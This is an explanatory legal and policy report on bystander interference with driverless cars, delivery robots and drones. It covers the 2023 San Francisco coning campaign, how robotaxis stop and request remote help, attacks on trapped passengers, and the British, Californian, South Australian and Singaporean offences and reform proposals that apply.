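# Should It Be a Crime for the Public to Physically Disrupt Deployed Autonomous Systems?

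## How bystanders stop driverless vehicles and robots

Driverless taxis, sidewalk delivery robots and delivery drones are autonomous systems, which are machines that move in public space and control their own actions without a person on board or beside them steering. The operator is the company that runs the machine and is responsible for it. A bystander is anyone near the machine who is not its passenger or operator and has no official authority over it. Interference is any deliberate physical act by a bystander that stops, diverts, disables or damages the machine.

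Legislators can respond to interference in three broad ways. They can create a specific offence, which applies only when the target is an autonomous system. They can rely on ordinary law, meaning offences such as criminal damage, obstruction and assault that apply whether or not an autonomous system is involved. Or they can protect the public's ability to stop a machine. Supporters of this third approach want distributed oversight, in which many people, including members of the public, supervise machines alongside operators and officials.

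### The San Francisco cone campaign

In July 2023 an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel publicised a way to immobilise a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers, by placing a traffic cone on its hood. The practice became known as coning. The group's members coned cars belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, and to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi business.

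The group campaigned for cycling, walking and public transport, and had staged street theatre before. In 2022 members blocked cars parked in the bike lanes of Valencia Street and left signs reading "So sorry, just a minute". One activist told the technology newsletter Disconnect that the group borrowed the cone idea after a few members saw a cone on a driverless car at Critical Mass, a mass bicycle ride, and noticed that the car no longer moved. The group called a "Week of Cone" to draw attention to the state regulator's vote on robotaxis, scheduled for 13 July. In a video, it invited anyone in the city to join in (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*).

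A reporter for the local news site Mission Local (2023) rode along on Saturday 8 July with four members on bicycles. They stopped three cars before quitting at eleven, compared with about ten on their best night that week. They aimed only at empty cars, kept away from bus stops and from cars in the middle of an intersection, and said they took no cones that were marking real hazards. But the car windows were too dark to see through, and at least once they tried to put a cone on a Waymo with a woman inside, who swore at them. Afterwards they agreed to call out "clear" once they were sure a car was empty.

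Waymo's spokesperson told Mission Local that coning was vandalism and encouraged unsafe behaviour on the roads, and that the company would report unwanted interference to the police. Cruise said the activists were obstructing free rides for late-night workers and risked creating traffic jams, but told Taylor that the effect on its fleet was small. The police had not yet said whether coning was a crime.

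The regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, postponed its vote to 10 August. The activists took the delay as "a sign that our campaign is working", but they gave no evidence that the campaign had caused it. The commission then approved both companies' applications by three votes to one. The decision changed less than either side's slogans suggested. According to the commission's release, CPUC (2023), both companies could already offer free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise could also charge for driverless rides in limited areas between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., while Waymo could charge only with a safety driver on board. The vote let both companies charge for driverless rides at any hour.

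San Francisco's city government filed motions to halt the permits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). That month, a Cruise car's collision with a fire truck led the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to make the company halve the number of cars it ran, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023). The cones won the activists wide publicity, with one post drawing some 4.6 million views, but no one has shown that they changed the rules.

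### How many machines there are now

Robotaxi fleets were much smaller in 2023 than they are now. At a hearing that August, Waymo put its San Francisco fleet at 250 cars, and Cruise said it ran 300 by night and 100 by day (*Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco*, Axios, 2023). Waymo alone now has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives a target of 8,000 for the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in little more than two months.

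The cars are concentrated in a few places. Bloomberg's September estimates put more than 1,200 Waymos in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in newer markets such as Denver (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). By October, Waymo was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated from the regulator's data that the company completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, its record for the state. Tesla and Zoox run smaller American services.

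China has fleets of comparable size. Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, is the country's largest robotaxi operator, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Morgan Stanley estimates that China could have a million robotaxis by 2035, according to the same article. Apollo Go's rival Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September, according to DoNews' *小马智行Q3 Robotaxi收入同比增165.4%，加速扩大海内外城市覆盖与车队规模*.

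Unlike robotaxis, delivery robots and drones carry no passengers, so a person who stops one delays a meal or a parcel but strands nobody. A delivery robot is also light enough to pick up. Disabling a drone is more dangerous because it may fall on someone.

### What happens when a robotaxi meets something unexpected

A driverless vehicle responds to a cone on its hood or a person standing in the road much as it would to a burst water main.

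A driverless car's software uses cameras and laser sensors to identify what is around the car and predict what will move. It then looks for a way to continue by slowing down, steering around an obstacle, backing up or waiting. Developers set it to err on the side of caution. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told KQED that they do this because a safety violation would be so serious, and that as a result the car sometimes brakes hard or stops in the middle of the road when it could safely have driven on. Wan worked with open-source data, so the finding is not specific to Waymo's or Cruise's software.

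The reason cones stop driverless cars so well is less clear than news coverage implies. Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) gives two explanations: that the software reads cones as marking a no-go zone, and that a cone blocks the cameras. Waymo said in 2023 that the activists misunderstood how its cars operate, but neither it nor Cruise answered KQED's question about the cause.

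If the software finds no acceptable way forward, the car makes a safe stop, entering a stationary state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Ideally the car pulls over first. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), written for US senator Edward Markey, describes how one of Aurora's driverless trucks pulls safely off the freeway if no human answers its request for help. A car with a cone on its hood does not pull over. It puts on its flashing lights and stays where it is, which was the middle of Steiner Street on the night of Mission Local's ride-along. The stop is safe in the sense that the car will not hit anything, but it may still be a problem for drivers stuck behind the car or a passenger who badly wants to leave.

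Remote assistance comes next, with staff at a distance advising a vehicle that is stuck or uncertain. The software sends a request, often before the car has stopped, and an available agent looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path. At Waymo this takes seconds on average. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents do not steer, and the software can reject their suggestions. Waymo's reply to Markey, one of the letters published with Interiano's, gives the example of a car that held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

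The software does not always reject wrong information from remote agents. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a finding by federal crash investigators that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car wrong information.

All seven companies that Markey questioned declined to say how often their vehicles need this help. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops by Waymo in California's figures for July to September 2026, or about four for every hundred rides and roughly 1,760 a day. Bystanders presumably cause a small share of these stops. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) gives a construction zone as its example of why a vehicle might need help.

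Waymo's remote agents respond to requests from a car's software rather than watching the cars for trouble. A bystander who sees a problem that the software has not registered therefore cannot count on a remote agent having seen it too.

When advice fails, Tesla's staff can try driving the car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour, to avoid waiting for a field worker or the emergency services. Waymo has no remote drivers. It has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February had used it only in training. Otherwise, the car has to wait for someone to come. In 2023 a technician would come to reset it, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023), and Safe Street Rebel estimated that company teams could arrive within ten minutes.

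The ten-minute figure is for one car on a quiet night, and delays can be much longer when many cars stop at once. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that more than a hundred Apollo Go cars froze at the same time in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some of them on elevated roads, and that passengers sat in them for up to two hours. No bystander had touched the cars. Remote help can fail for a whole fleet in at least two ways. The cars may lose their wireless connection, or the connection may hold while the software rejects everything the remote agents suggest. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society raises both as possible reasons for Waymo's trouble during a power outage.

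### Six kinds of interference

Coning is one kind of interference among several, and the kinds differ most in what it takes to undo them.

| Kind | What the bystander does | What gets the machine moving again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stepping in front | Stands, walks or parks in its path | The person or vehicle leaves |
| Reversible immobilisation | Places a removable object on or around it, as in coning | Someone takes the object away; staff may have to reset the machine |
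| Covering or tampering with sensors | Blocks, soils or alters the instruments it steers by | Cleaning or repair |
| Taking or moving the machine | Pushes it, tips it over or carries it off | The operator rights or retrieves it |
| Damage | Breaks, slashes or burns it | Repair or replacement |
| Trapping passengers | Keeps an occupied vehicle from leaving, by any means | The bystander gives up or help arrives |

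Real incidents often combine these methods. In Denver this autumn, a man has been pulling his car in front of Waymos, setting out cones to keep them there, and throwing eggs at them. He did this seven times in October alone, Tangermann writes. His actions involve both stepping in front and reversible immobilisation, and Denver's prosecutors have had to consider whether the eggs count as damage. If a cone works by blocking the cameras, coning is also partly sensor tampering, though it leaves nothing to clean or repair. Demonstrators in downtown Los Angeles did far more damage in June 2025, when they smashed, spray-painted and burned at least six Waymos, according to Gioino. Before robotaxis, when rental companies filled San Francisco's sidewalks with electric scooters, residents took some and threw them into the bay.

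A cone that merely stops an empty driverless car will trap the passenger in an occupied one. In July 2026, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that an attack on a Waymo in San Francisco had left its passenger helpless and in serious danger. A human driver might have reversed away. By Hubbard's count, Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9 percent of the miles they drove in California last quarter, so a bystander who wants to stop only empty cars has many to choose from. But as Safe Street Rebel found, it can be hard to tell from the street whether a car is occupied.

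### Four motives

People interfere with machines in protest, out of mischief, out of hostility to a passenger, or to prevent harm. Each motive can lead to different kinds of acts. Safe Street Rebel used cones in its protest, while demonstrators in Los Angeles burned cars. People who attack an occupied robotaxi may be targeting the rider, or may hate the car and not care who is inside, but the rider is trapped in both cases.

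Motive can also be hard to establish. The Denver man's car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing service that competes with Waymo, so Tangermann suspects a grievance about jobs. That would make the egging a kind of protest, but the man may equally just enjoy doing it.

The legal question becomes difficult when a bystander interferes to prevent harm. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked ambulances in Austin during a shooting. A police officer who moves such a car is using official power, and so is not a bystander. But a passer-by who shoves it out of the way, or stands in front of it to keep it from driving into the scene, is interfering with an autonomous system as much as someone who throws eggs at it. A statute can protect the passer-by with a reasonable cause exception, which covers justified interference by people without formal authority. Someone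 then has to decide whether the danger was real, usually after the event and perhaps from the car's own video.

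## What the law already prohibits

Most ways of interfering with a driverless car were crimes before driverless cars existed. Laws against damaging property, blocking roads and endangering traffic rarely depend on whether a vehicle has a driver. The hard cases are those that cause no damage and put nobody at risk, as is often true of coning, which means placing a traffic cone on a car's hood to immobilize it.

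### Britain's review

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission concluded in *Automated Vehicles* (2022) that most conceivable forms of interference with automated vehicles were already criminal. Obstructing the highway and damaging a vehicle are both offences. Hacking into a vehicle's software breaches the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and the penalties are heavier if the hacker puts people in serious danger or risks major disruption to transport. A motorist who keeps cutting in front of an automated vehicle may be guilty of driving without reasonable consideration for other road users. That offence requires the driving to inconvenience another person, though, so it may not cover someone who cuts in front of an empty robotaxi on an otherwise empty road.

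The commissions recommended closing three gaps, one of which concerned software and sensors. Tampering with a vehicle's brakes or another part of its "mechanism" is an offence, but the statute did not define "mechanism", and a court might have limited it to physical apparatus. The commissions wanted the term to cover every physical part of an automated vehicle, including its sensors, and any software installed in it.

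Another gap concerned vehicles without a driving seat. In England and Wales, theft requires an intention to deprive the owner of the property permanently, so joyriding is covered by a separate offence of taking a "conveyance" without consent. The definition of a conveyance covers things built to carry people but excludes those that can be controlled only from outside. The commissions imagined a group of people picking up an automated pizza delivery vehicle and leaving it on top of a bus shelter, which did not appear to be a crime under the law as it stood. They recommended extending the offence to all motor vehicles.

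The last gap in the law concerned interference that causes death. Prosecutors could charge manslaughter, but that charge was poorly suited to these cases. In *R v Meeking* (2012), the court held that a woman was guilty of unlawful act manslaughter because her dangerous interference with a vehicle had caused a death. Critics objected that the underlying offence amounts to negligence, which is not enough to support that kind of manslaughter. The commissions proposed a new offence for interference that causes death or serious injury.

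They also noticed a smaller gap in the law. A laser beam must dazzle or distract whoever is controlling the vehicle, or be likely to, before the Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018 applies. Shining a laser at the sensors of a car with nobody in control is therefore not an offence under that Act, although it may still be another offence if it is obviously dangerous.

Some of the people the commissions consulted wanted the tampering offence to cover roadside beacons, networks and other infrastructure that automated vehicles rely on, and most respondents saw merit in the idea. The commissions decided against it, reasoning that damaging such equipment, interfering with it dangerously or hacking into it was already criminal. The extension would have added only acts too minor to count as damage or dangerous interference, such as splashing mud on a road sign, and they did not think the criminal law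 should reach those. Their proposal did cover such acts against the vehicle itself, so a person who deliberately smeared mud over a car's camera could be guilty without damaging it or endangering anyone.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission assumed that pedestrians, cyclists and horse riders would keep their existing access to roads when automated vehicles were introduced. Walking across the road in front of a robotaxi is an ordinary use of the street, even if the car has to brake, but standing there to keep it from leaving is obstruction.

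### The British offences now

The most relevant sections of the Road Traffic Act 1988 are section 25 on tampering, section 22A on causing danger, and section 22B on causing death or serious injury.

Section 25 makes it an offence to get on to a motor vehicle, or tamper with its brakes or other mechanism, without lawful authority or reasonable cause while it is on a road or in a council car park. The maximum penalty is a £1,000 fine. Tampering has to involve more than touching the vehicle, but it need not cause damage or danger.

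The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* widened the section by expanding the meaning of "mechanism". The term now includes equipment designed to let something other than a person in the vehicle control its motion, or to help with that control, along with software and other electronic information stored in such equipment. Cameras and laser sensors therefore count if the car steers by them. The change took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*.

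The new definition is narrower than the commissions recommended. They proposed covering any physical part of an automated vehicle, which would have included the hood. The Act adds only the equipment involved in controlling the vehicle's motion, which does not include the hood. This difference could determine whether putting a cone on the hood is an offence.

Section 22A carries up to seven years in prison. It covers a person who intentionally puts something on or over a road, or interferes with a vehicle, bicycle or traffic equipment. The prosecution has to show that, in the circumstances, it would have been obvious to a reasonable person that the act risked injury or serious damage to property. Failing to think about the risk is no defence. The court also takes into account anything the accused knew, so knowing that drivers take a bend fast counts against someone who immobilises a car just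 beyond it.

Like section 25, section 22A exempts people with lawful authority or reasonable cause. Lawful authority protects mechanics and developers. Reasonable cause, as the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission explain it, protects people without formal authority whose actions should not be criminal. A bystander would need this second protection, but the explanation is nearly circular, so they could not easily tell beforehand whether a court would approve of pushing a robotaxi out of an ambulance's way.

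Section 22B, the offence for deaths and serious injuries, builds on section 22A. The prosecution has to prove three things:

- the accused committed the section 22A offence;
- this caused an authorised automated vehicle, meaning one the government has approved as able to drive itself, to commit a traffic infraction;
- the infraction killed or seriously injured another person.

The offence carries a maximum sentence of 14 years. Someone who covers a stop sign could be guilty of it if a driverless car then drives through the junction without stopping and kills a cyclist. The offence would not apply to attackers who trap a robotaxi and then beat its passenger, because no traffic infraction caused the injury. They would face assault charges instead.

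Section 22B comes closest to a specific offence in British law, since it applies only when an automated vehicle is involved. But its purpose is to protect people from a vehicle that someone has made dangerous, and it does not increase the penalty for stopping or wrecking the vehicle itself. It also may not yet be usable, because the official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still marked it as not in force in spring 2026.

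The sections that create section 22B and widen section 25 do not amend the law on vehicle-taking, so they do not implement the commissions' proposal on the pizza vehicle.

Scotland has section 25 but neither section 22A nor section 22B. Its prosecutors rely on the common-law offence of culpable and reckless conduct, which is flexible and covers much the same behaviour. In one case, a farmer was found guilty after setting fire to a field for a legitimate purpose. Smoke drifted over a road, a vehicle stopped, and another hit it and pushed it down an embankment. Scots law would probably also cover the pizza vehicle case, because theft there includes taking something for a "nefarious purpose" without meaning to keep it. The commissions first proposed extending section 22A to Scotland, but dropped the idea after Scottish advocates argued that it would add uncertainty.

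### California's offences

California has no British-style review to draw on, but its general offences cover similar ground.

Section 594 of the California Penal Code defines vandalism as maliciously damaging, destroying or defacing someone else's property. Malice includes a wish to annoy or injure someone. If the damage comes to $400 or more, prosecutors can charge it as a felony. Burning a robotaxi, spray-painting it or slashing its tires is plainly vandalism.

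Section 10852 of the Vehicle Code makes it a misdemeanour to willfully injure or tamper with a vehicle without the owner's consent. Unlike the British offence, it covers the whole vehicle and does not require proof of interference with a mechanism.

Section 647c of the Penal Code covers anyone who willfully and maliciously obstructs the free movement of a person in a street or other public place. A protester who blocks a robotaxi may be guilty if a passenger is inside, or if the car is empty but other drivers are stuck behind it. Stopping an empty car does not seem to be enough if no person is obstructed.

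The operator can also sue for trespass to chattels, the civil wrong of interfering with another person's movable property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that a former employee's critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff were not a trespass to the company's computers, because they did not damage the computers or impair how they worked. An owner who sues over lost use must show that the loss lasted for a substantial time.

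### A cone in a quiet street

Suppose an empty robotaxi is waiting at the side of a quiet residential street in daylight. Someone sets a traffic cone on its hood and walks off. The car turns on its flashing lights and stays put for ten minutes, until a technician removes the cone. The hood is not scratched, and no other vehicle comes by.

Intention and the lack of the owner's consent would be easy to prove under either system, so the outcome depends on the other elements.

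| Offence or civil wrong | Element in dispute | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| England: criminal damage | Damage, which can be temporary | Probably not met |
| England: tampering (section 25) | Interference with the mechanism | Depends on why the car stopped |
| England: causing danger (section 22A) | Obvious danger | Probably not met |
| England: obstructing the highway | Blocking free passage along the road | Weak at the side of a quiet street |
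| California: vandalism | Damage or defacement | Probably not met |
| California: vehicle tampering | Tampering with the vehicle | Probably met |
| California: obstruction | Blocking a person's movement | Not met |
| California: trespass to chattels | Damage or substantial loss of use | Probably not met |

Vandalism is one of the weaker charges for coning on these facts, although Waymo called it that in 2023. English courts have treated water-soluble paint on a pavement as criminal damage, but not spit on a raincoat, because the spit wiped off easily and left the coat neither imperfect nor inoperative. A cone is even easier to remove. A prosecutor could argue that the car was inoperative while the cone was there, but that would greatly stretch the meaning of "damage".

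Tampering is the more promising charge, but in England it depends on how the cone stopped the car, which the companies have not explained. If the cone blocked a camera, the person who put it there interfered with equipment that helps control the car's motion, which section 25 now covers. If the software recognised the cone and kept the car still, the equipment worked as intended. The prosecution would then have to argue that showing a machine something that makes it stop is tampering. A person standing in front of the car does the same thing, and it would be odd to say that they had tampered with its mechanism.

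California's prosecutors could avoid that problem because the state's offence is not limited to tampering with the mechanism. They would still have to persuade a court that placing an object on a car and leaving it there is tampering. A court seems likely to accept this if the object was put there only to disable the car, but it is a matter of interpretation.

Small changes to the facts can make coning much more serious. On a fast road at night, the danger that section 22A requires would be obvious. If a passenger were inside, California's obstruction offence could apply, and possibly false imprisonment if the passenger could not get out. Section 22A also protects traffic equipment, including anything a highway authority has lawfully placed on or near a road, so taking a cone that was marking a hole could be a more serious crime than putting it on the car. Safe Street Rebel's members said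 they left such cones alone.

### Laws that protect particular machines

American federal law protects drones much more strongly than robotaxis. Title 18, section 32 of the United States Code makes it a crime to willfully damage, destroy or disable an aircraft used in interstate air commerce, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Congress wrote it with passenger planes in mind, but federal law defines an aircraft broadly enough to include a drone. Someone who brings down a delivery drone with a net could in principle face the same charge as someone who sabotages an airliner. The statute does not distinguish between autonomous and piloted aircraft, so it is not a specific offence in the sense used here.

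The code published by the Iowa Legislature (2021) allows delivery robots weighing up to 550 pounds before cargo, but provides that a robot operating within the rules is not a vehicle for the purposes of the state's transport title. The New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Device* (2022) contains a similar rule. Offences in those codes that protect "vehicles" would therefore not normally protect a robot, though a person who smashed one could still face charges for damaging property.

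The New Hampshire General Court's *Special Rules for Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* gives a robot on the sidewalk a pedestrian's rights and duties, but requires it to yield to actual pedestrians and prohibits it from unreasonably interfering with them.

South Australia and Singapore have gone further and made it a specific offence to hinder driverless vehicles, but only in officially approved operations.

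South Australia acted first, with its *Motor Vehicles (Trials of Automotive Technologies) Amendment Act 2016*. As enacted, it penalises anyone who hinders or obstructs an authorised trial, or interferes with its equipment, without reasonable excuse. Interfering with an electronic signal to or from the equipment also counts, so the offence covers jamming. The maximum fine is A$10,000, four times the maximum for a participant who breaks a condition of the trial's legal exemptions. Unusually, no prosecution connected with a trial can begin without the responsible minister's consent.

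Singapore adopted nearly the same wording in 2017, in section 6E of the *Road Traffic Act 1961* (Singapore Statutes Online). The offence covers interference with trials and with any other "approved special use" of an autonomous vehicle on a road, which could include a regular service. The maximum fine is S$5,000, with no prison term, whereas tampering with a car's fuel gauge can bring the same fine or three months in jail. The section under which the government approves trials and special uses expires after 24 August 2027. Unless Parliament extends it, there will be few, if any, approved uses left for the interference offence to cover.

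Both laws would make the cone in the quiet street a much simpler case, provided that the robotaxi was part of an approved operation. The prosecution would only need to prove that the cone hindered the operation, not that it caused damage or danger or interfered with a particular part. Under both laws, the accused has a defence if they can prove that they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that they were getting in the way. This would help someone who wandered into a vehicle trial by accident, but an activist who stopped the car deliberately, or a bystander who stopped it to prevent a crash, would have to rely on reasonable excuse.

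### Recent American bills

American legislators have been busy with driverless cars in 2026, but the main bills in California and Congress are about the companies' conduct.

California's Senate Bill 1246 would set standards for operating autonomous vehicles remotely and for dealing with emergencies. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, vehicles would need a manual override, or remote staff would need to be able to put them in neutral in an emergency. The state would also set guidelines for training people to use the override. The bill specifies that violating it is not a crime. It passed the legislature and went to the governor for signature, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* (Office of Senator Dave Cortese). The senator's office presents the bill as a way to give local emergency personnel the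 tools to deal with a disabled or obstructive vehicle, and does not mention members of the public.

Another California bill, AB 2193, would send the ticket to the manufacturer when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law while driving itself. A committee held the bill back on 14 May, according to CalMatters' *AB 2193* (2026). Fox 11's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* reported that police in the state can already cite the companies under a law that took effect in July.

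Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill in Congress after a series of incidents in which driverless cars blocked ambulances and fire trucks or drove into crime scenes. His office's *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* describes the problem as companies giving emergency services too little information and training. The bill would hold companies accountable for hotlines and training for first responders, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026).

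An older Arizona bill, the House of Representatives' *autonomous vehicles; safety features; prohibitions* (2019), introduced for the 2020 session, would have prohibited people from overriding an autonomous vehicle's safety features. It covered only changing the vehicle's program, modifying it mechanically, or placing a device on the steering wheel, such as a weight that makes the car detect a driver's hands when there are none, so it would not have prohibited putting a cone on the hood.

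None of these bills would make it a crime for a bystander to stop a robotaxi or a delivery robot. Another state legislature may have considered such an offence with less publicity. In California, though, a prosecutor who wants to charge someone for coning still has to use laws written for cars with drivers.

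## The case for a specific offence

Many supporters of a specific offence gave their reasons in a British consultation, before robotaxis were common anywhere. In November 2018 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked whether the criminal law was adequate to deter interference with automated vehicles. By the commissions' count, 178 people and organisations responded to the consultation. Of the 85 that answered the question about new offences, 53 wanted some, 13 saw no need and 19 gave another answer. FiveAI, a British developer of self-driving software, wanted it to be an offence to "bully" or "game" the vehicles.

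The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission later put forward narrower proposals in a consultation that closed in March 2021. Their *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022) reports larger majorities in favour of these proposals.

| Question | Consultation | Answered | In favour | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create new interference offences? | 2018–19 | 85 | 53 | 13 |
| Re-enact existing offences with a clear label? | 2018–19 | 71 | 48 | 17 |
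| Make it an offence to take any motor vehicle without authority? | 2018–19 | 85 | 74 | 3 |
| Review new corporate offences for developers? | 2018–19 | 94 | 79 | 4 |
| Extend the tampering offence to all parts and software? | 2020–21 | 69 | 59 | 0 |
| Add an offence for interference that kills or seriously injures? | 2020–21 | 63 | 60 | 3 |

These views come from people who chose to respond, and more than half of the first group skipped the question about new offences. The respondents were also mostly predicting trouble, though riders in American cities have since experienced some.

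### Passengers who cannot drive away

On 9 May 2026, two men stopped a Waymo at Pierce and Lombard streets in San Francisco while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), one of them grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed still while they climbed on it and smashed its windows. Watson asked remote support to move the car, but the staff declined. He could not honk the horn either, Barmann reported in July. The attack lasted about ten minutes, and Watson thought the men would kill him. He reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy.

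Doug Fulop and two other passengers had a similar experience in January. A man punched the windows of their Waymo, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). They could not drive the car themselves, and running did not seem safe because the man was trying the locked doors. After about six minutes, onlookers began cheering the attacker on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

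People can stop an occupied driverless car without using violence. In autumn 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo on Mission Street and demanded the phone number of its passenger, Amina Green. She repeatedly asked them to move and feared that more men would crowd around. KQED reported that the exchange lasted a few minutes and that the car stayed stalled for a while after the men left. Another video from that year shows three women screaming as vandals spray-paint their robotaxi. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 853* describes a third San Francisco case, in which a man blocked the sensors of a car carrying Robert Moreno and his husband, and Waymo's support team advised them to stay inside.

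A taxi driver could have driven away from most of these people. The Autopian points out that stopping for anyone who approaches is often sensible, but can be exactly wrong for the rider when that person is hostile. A 2018 consultation paper from the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart had already cited research by Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, on people's worry about becoming "helpless and hapless passengers vulnerable to attack". The researchers thought existing laws covered many of the problems but might not deter people enough.

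One objection is that the violent attacks were already crimes. San Francisco prosecutors charged Walker Reed Quinn with felony vandalism in August 2025 over four incidents involving Waymos. The District Attorney alleges that in one of them he stomped on the windshield of an occupied car until it caved in. Supporters of a specific offence can reply that vandalism charges address the damage to the car rather than the harm to the passenger. Police classified the attack on Watson only as "malicious mischief". Waymo refused to give him the car's video, and Barmann writes that the police could not seek a warrant for it unless the company wanted to press charges. An offence of immobilising an occupied vehicle would put the passenger's interests first. But California already has offences of obstructing a person and false imprisonment, so the problem in Watson's case may lie more in how the police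 used the law than in what it covers.

The riders did not necessarily want a new crime either. Fulop blamed Waymo's policy of not intervening, and said he would avoid its cars at night unless the company changed it. Gazetteer SF reported on a passenger stuck in a Waymo while a man outside pulled a knife. In that article, the safety researcher Philip Koopman suggested that crisis specialists might take full control of a car in an emergency, but said the industry was not ready to answer the questions of responsibility this would raise. Green still felt safer in a Waymo than with some of her past ride-hailing drivers. When five men on e-bikes surrounded the car carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson in Los Angeles, he thought a human driver might have panicked and made things worse.

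Supporters can answer that passengers need protection while the companies work on a remedy, and that driving off with a person against the bumper could kill someone. That is a fair answer, though the law would help some passengers more than others. One more offence might have deterred the men who wanted Green's phone number, but it is unlikely to deter a man who is already threatening to kill three people. The case is also harder to make because Waymo called Fulop's attack a "rare occurrence" and Green's experience "exceedingly rare".

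### Machines that always give way

A pedestrian who steps in front of an ordinary car takes a risk, because the driver may be slow, distracted or angry. Developers try to remove that risk from driverless cars. Charles Fox studies the game theory of encounters between pedestrians and automated vehicles. He told the commissions he expected other road users to learn that the vehicle was completely safe and take priority over it every time, so that "the vehicle will make no progress".

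Fox proposed giving the vehicle a "credible threat", a small probability that it would actually hit people or otherwise make them worse off. Wayve, another British developer, said edging through pedestrians was likely to be necessary in most urban centres. FiveAI thought it reasonable for people who refused to move to expect some possibility of injury, at low speed. Most other respondents disliked the idea. One wrote, "Disabled, injured and drunk should all have more rights than a machine." Of the 125 who addressed the idea, about 60 were strongly opposed and about 30 argued in favour, usually with limits.

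If the car may not threaten anyone, the law has to deter people from obstructing it. Transport Systems Catapult suggested laws against obstructing automated vehicles, similar to American jaywalking laws, with the vehicles' sensor data as evidence. Addison Lee, a London minicab company, also thought it might be necessary to criminalise impeding them. Andrew Catlin, who worked for the Driving Skills Agency but was giving his own views, proposed a pedestrian equivalent of the offence of careless and inconsiderate driving. He imagined children or adults stepping out for fun to force emergency stops, which could make passengers uncomfortable or damage goods on board.

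Something like this happened one night in September 2025, when a crowd in San Francisco's Marina District cheered as men climbed on Waymos, and three of the cars were stalled at one point (Wang, 2025, *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California*). But Fox predicted that road users in general would routinely push in front of the cars, and a rowdy crowd at two in the morning is weak evidence of that. The number of rides Waymo completes in California is fairly strong evidence that its cars do make progress, at least with fleets of the present size.

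Sustrans, a walking and cycling charity, objected to any "creep" towards laws that would stop people crossing the road wherever they like. A group of rural rights-of-way managers added that most country roads have no footway, so people have to walk in the carriageway. The law firm Kennedys partly answered these concerns by proposing to punish only pedestrians who obstruct traffic deliberately. This would spare someone who wanders into the road, but its effect is less clear for someone who crosses confidently because the approaching car is a Waymo. She knew she would make the car stop, but she only wanted to cross. An offence would have to depend on whether stopping the vehicle was the person's purpose. FiveAI's term "bullying" could fit that test, but "gaming" fits it badly because it also describes what the woman did.

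### Telling people what is criminal

Some supporters cared less about creating new crimes than about labelling old ones. Of the 71 respondents who answered the question about labels, 48 saw advantages in re-enacting the law so that it plainly covered automated vehicles. (The published breakdown adds up to 81, probably because of a misprint in the number who gave other answers.)

The Senators of the College of Justice, who are Scotland's senior judges, thought people ought to be able to tell which acts are crimes. They warned that offences drafted for vehicles with drivers could leave the public ignorant of the law and lead to long arguments in court. In England, for example, the legality of putting a cone on a car's hood may depend on how the cone stopped the car, which the person who put it there cannot know. When the Chartered Institute of Legal Executives surveyed its members, more than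 three-quarters wanted the laws re-enacted. One compared using the existing legislation to making "a square fit into a triangle". The law firms Kennedys and Burges Salmon thought explicit wording would also reinforce the message that people should leave the vehicles alone.

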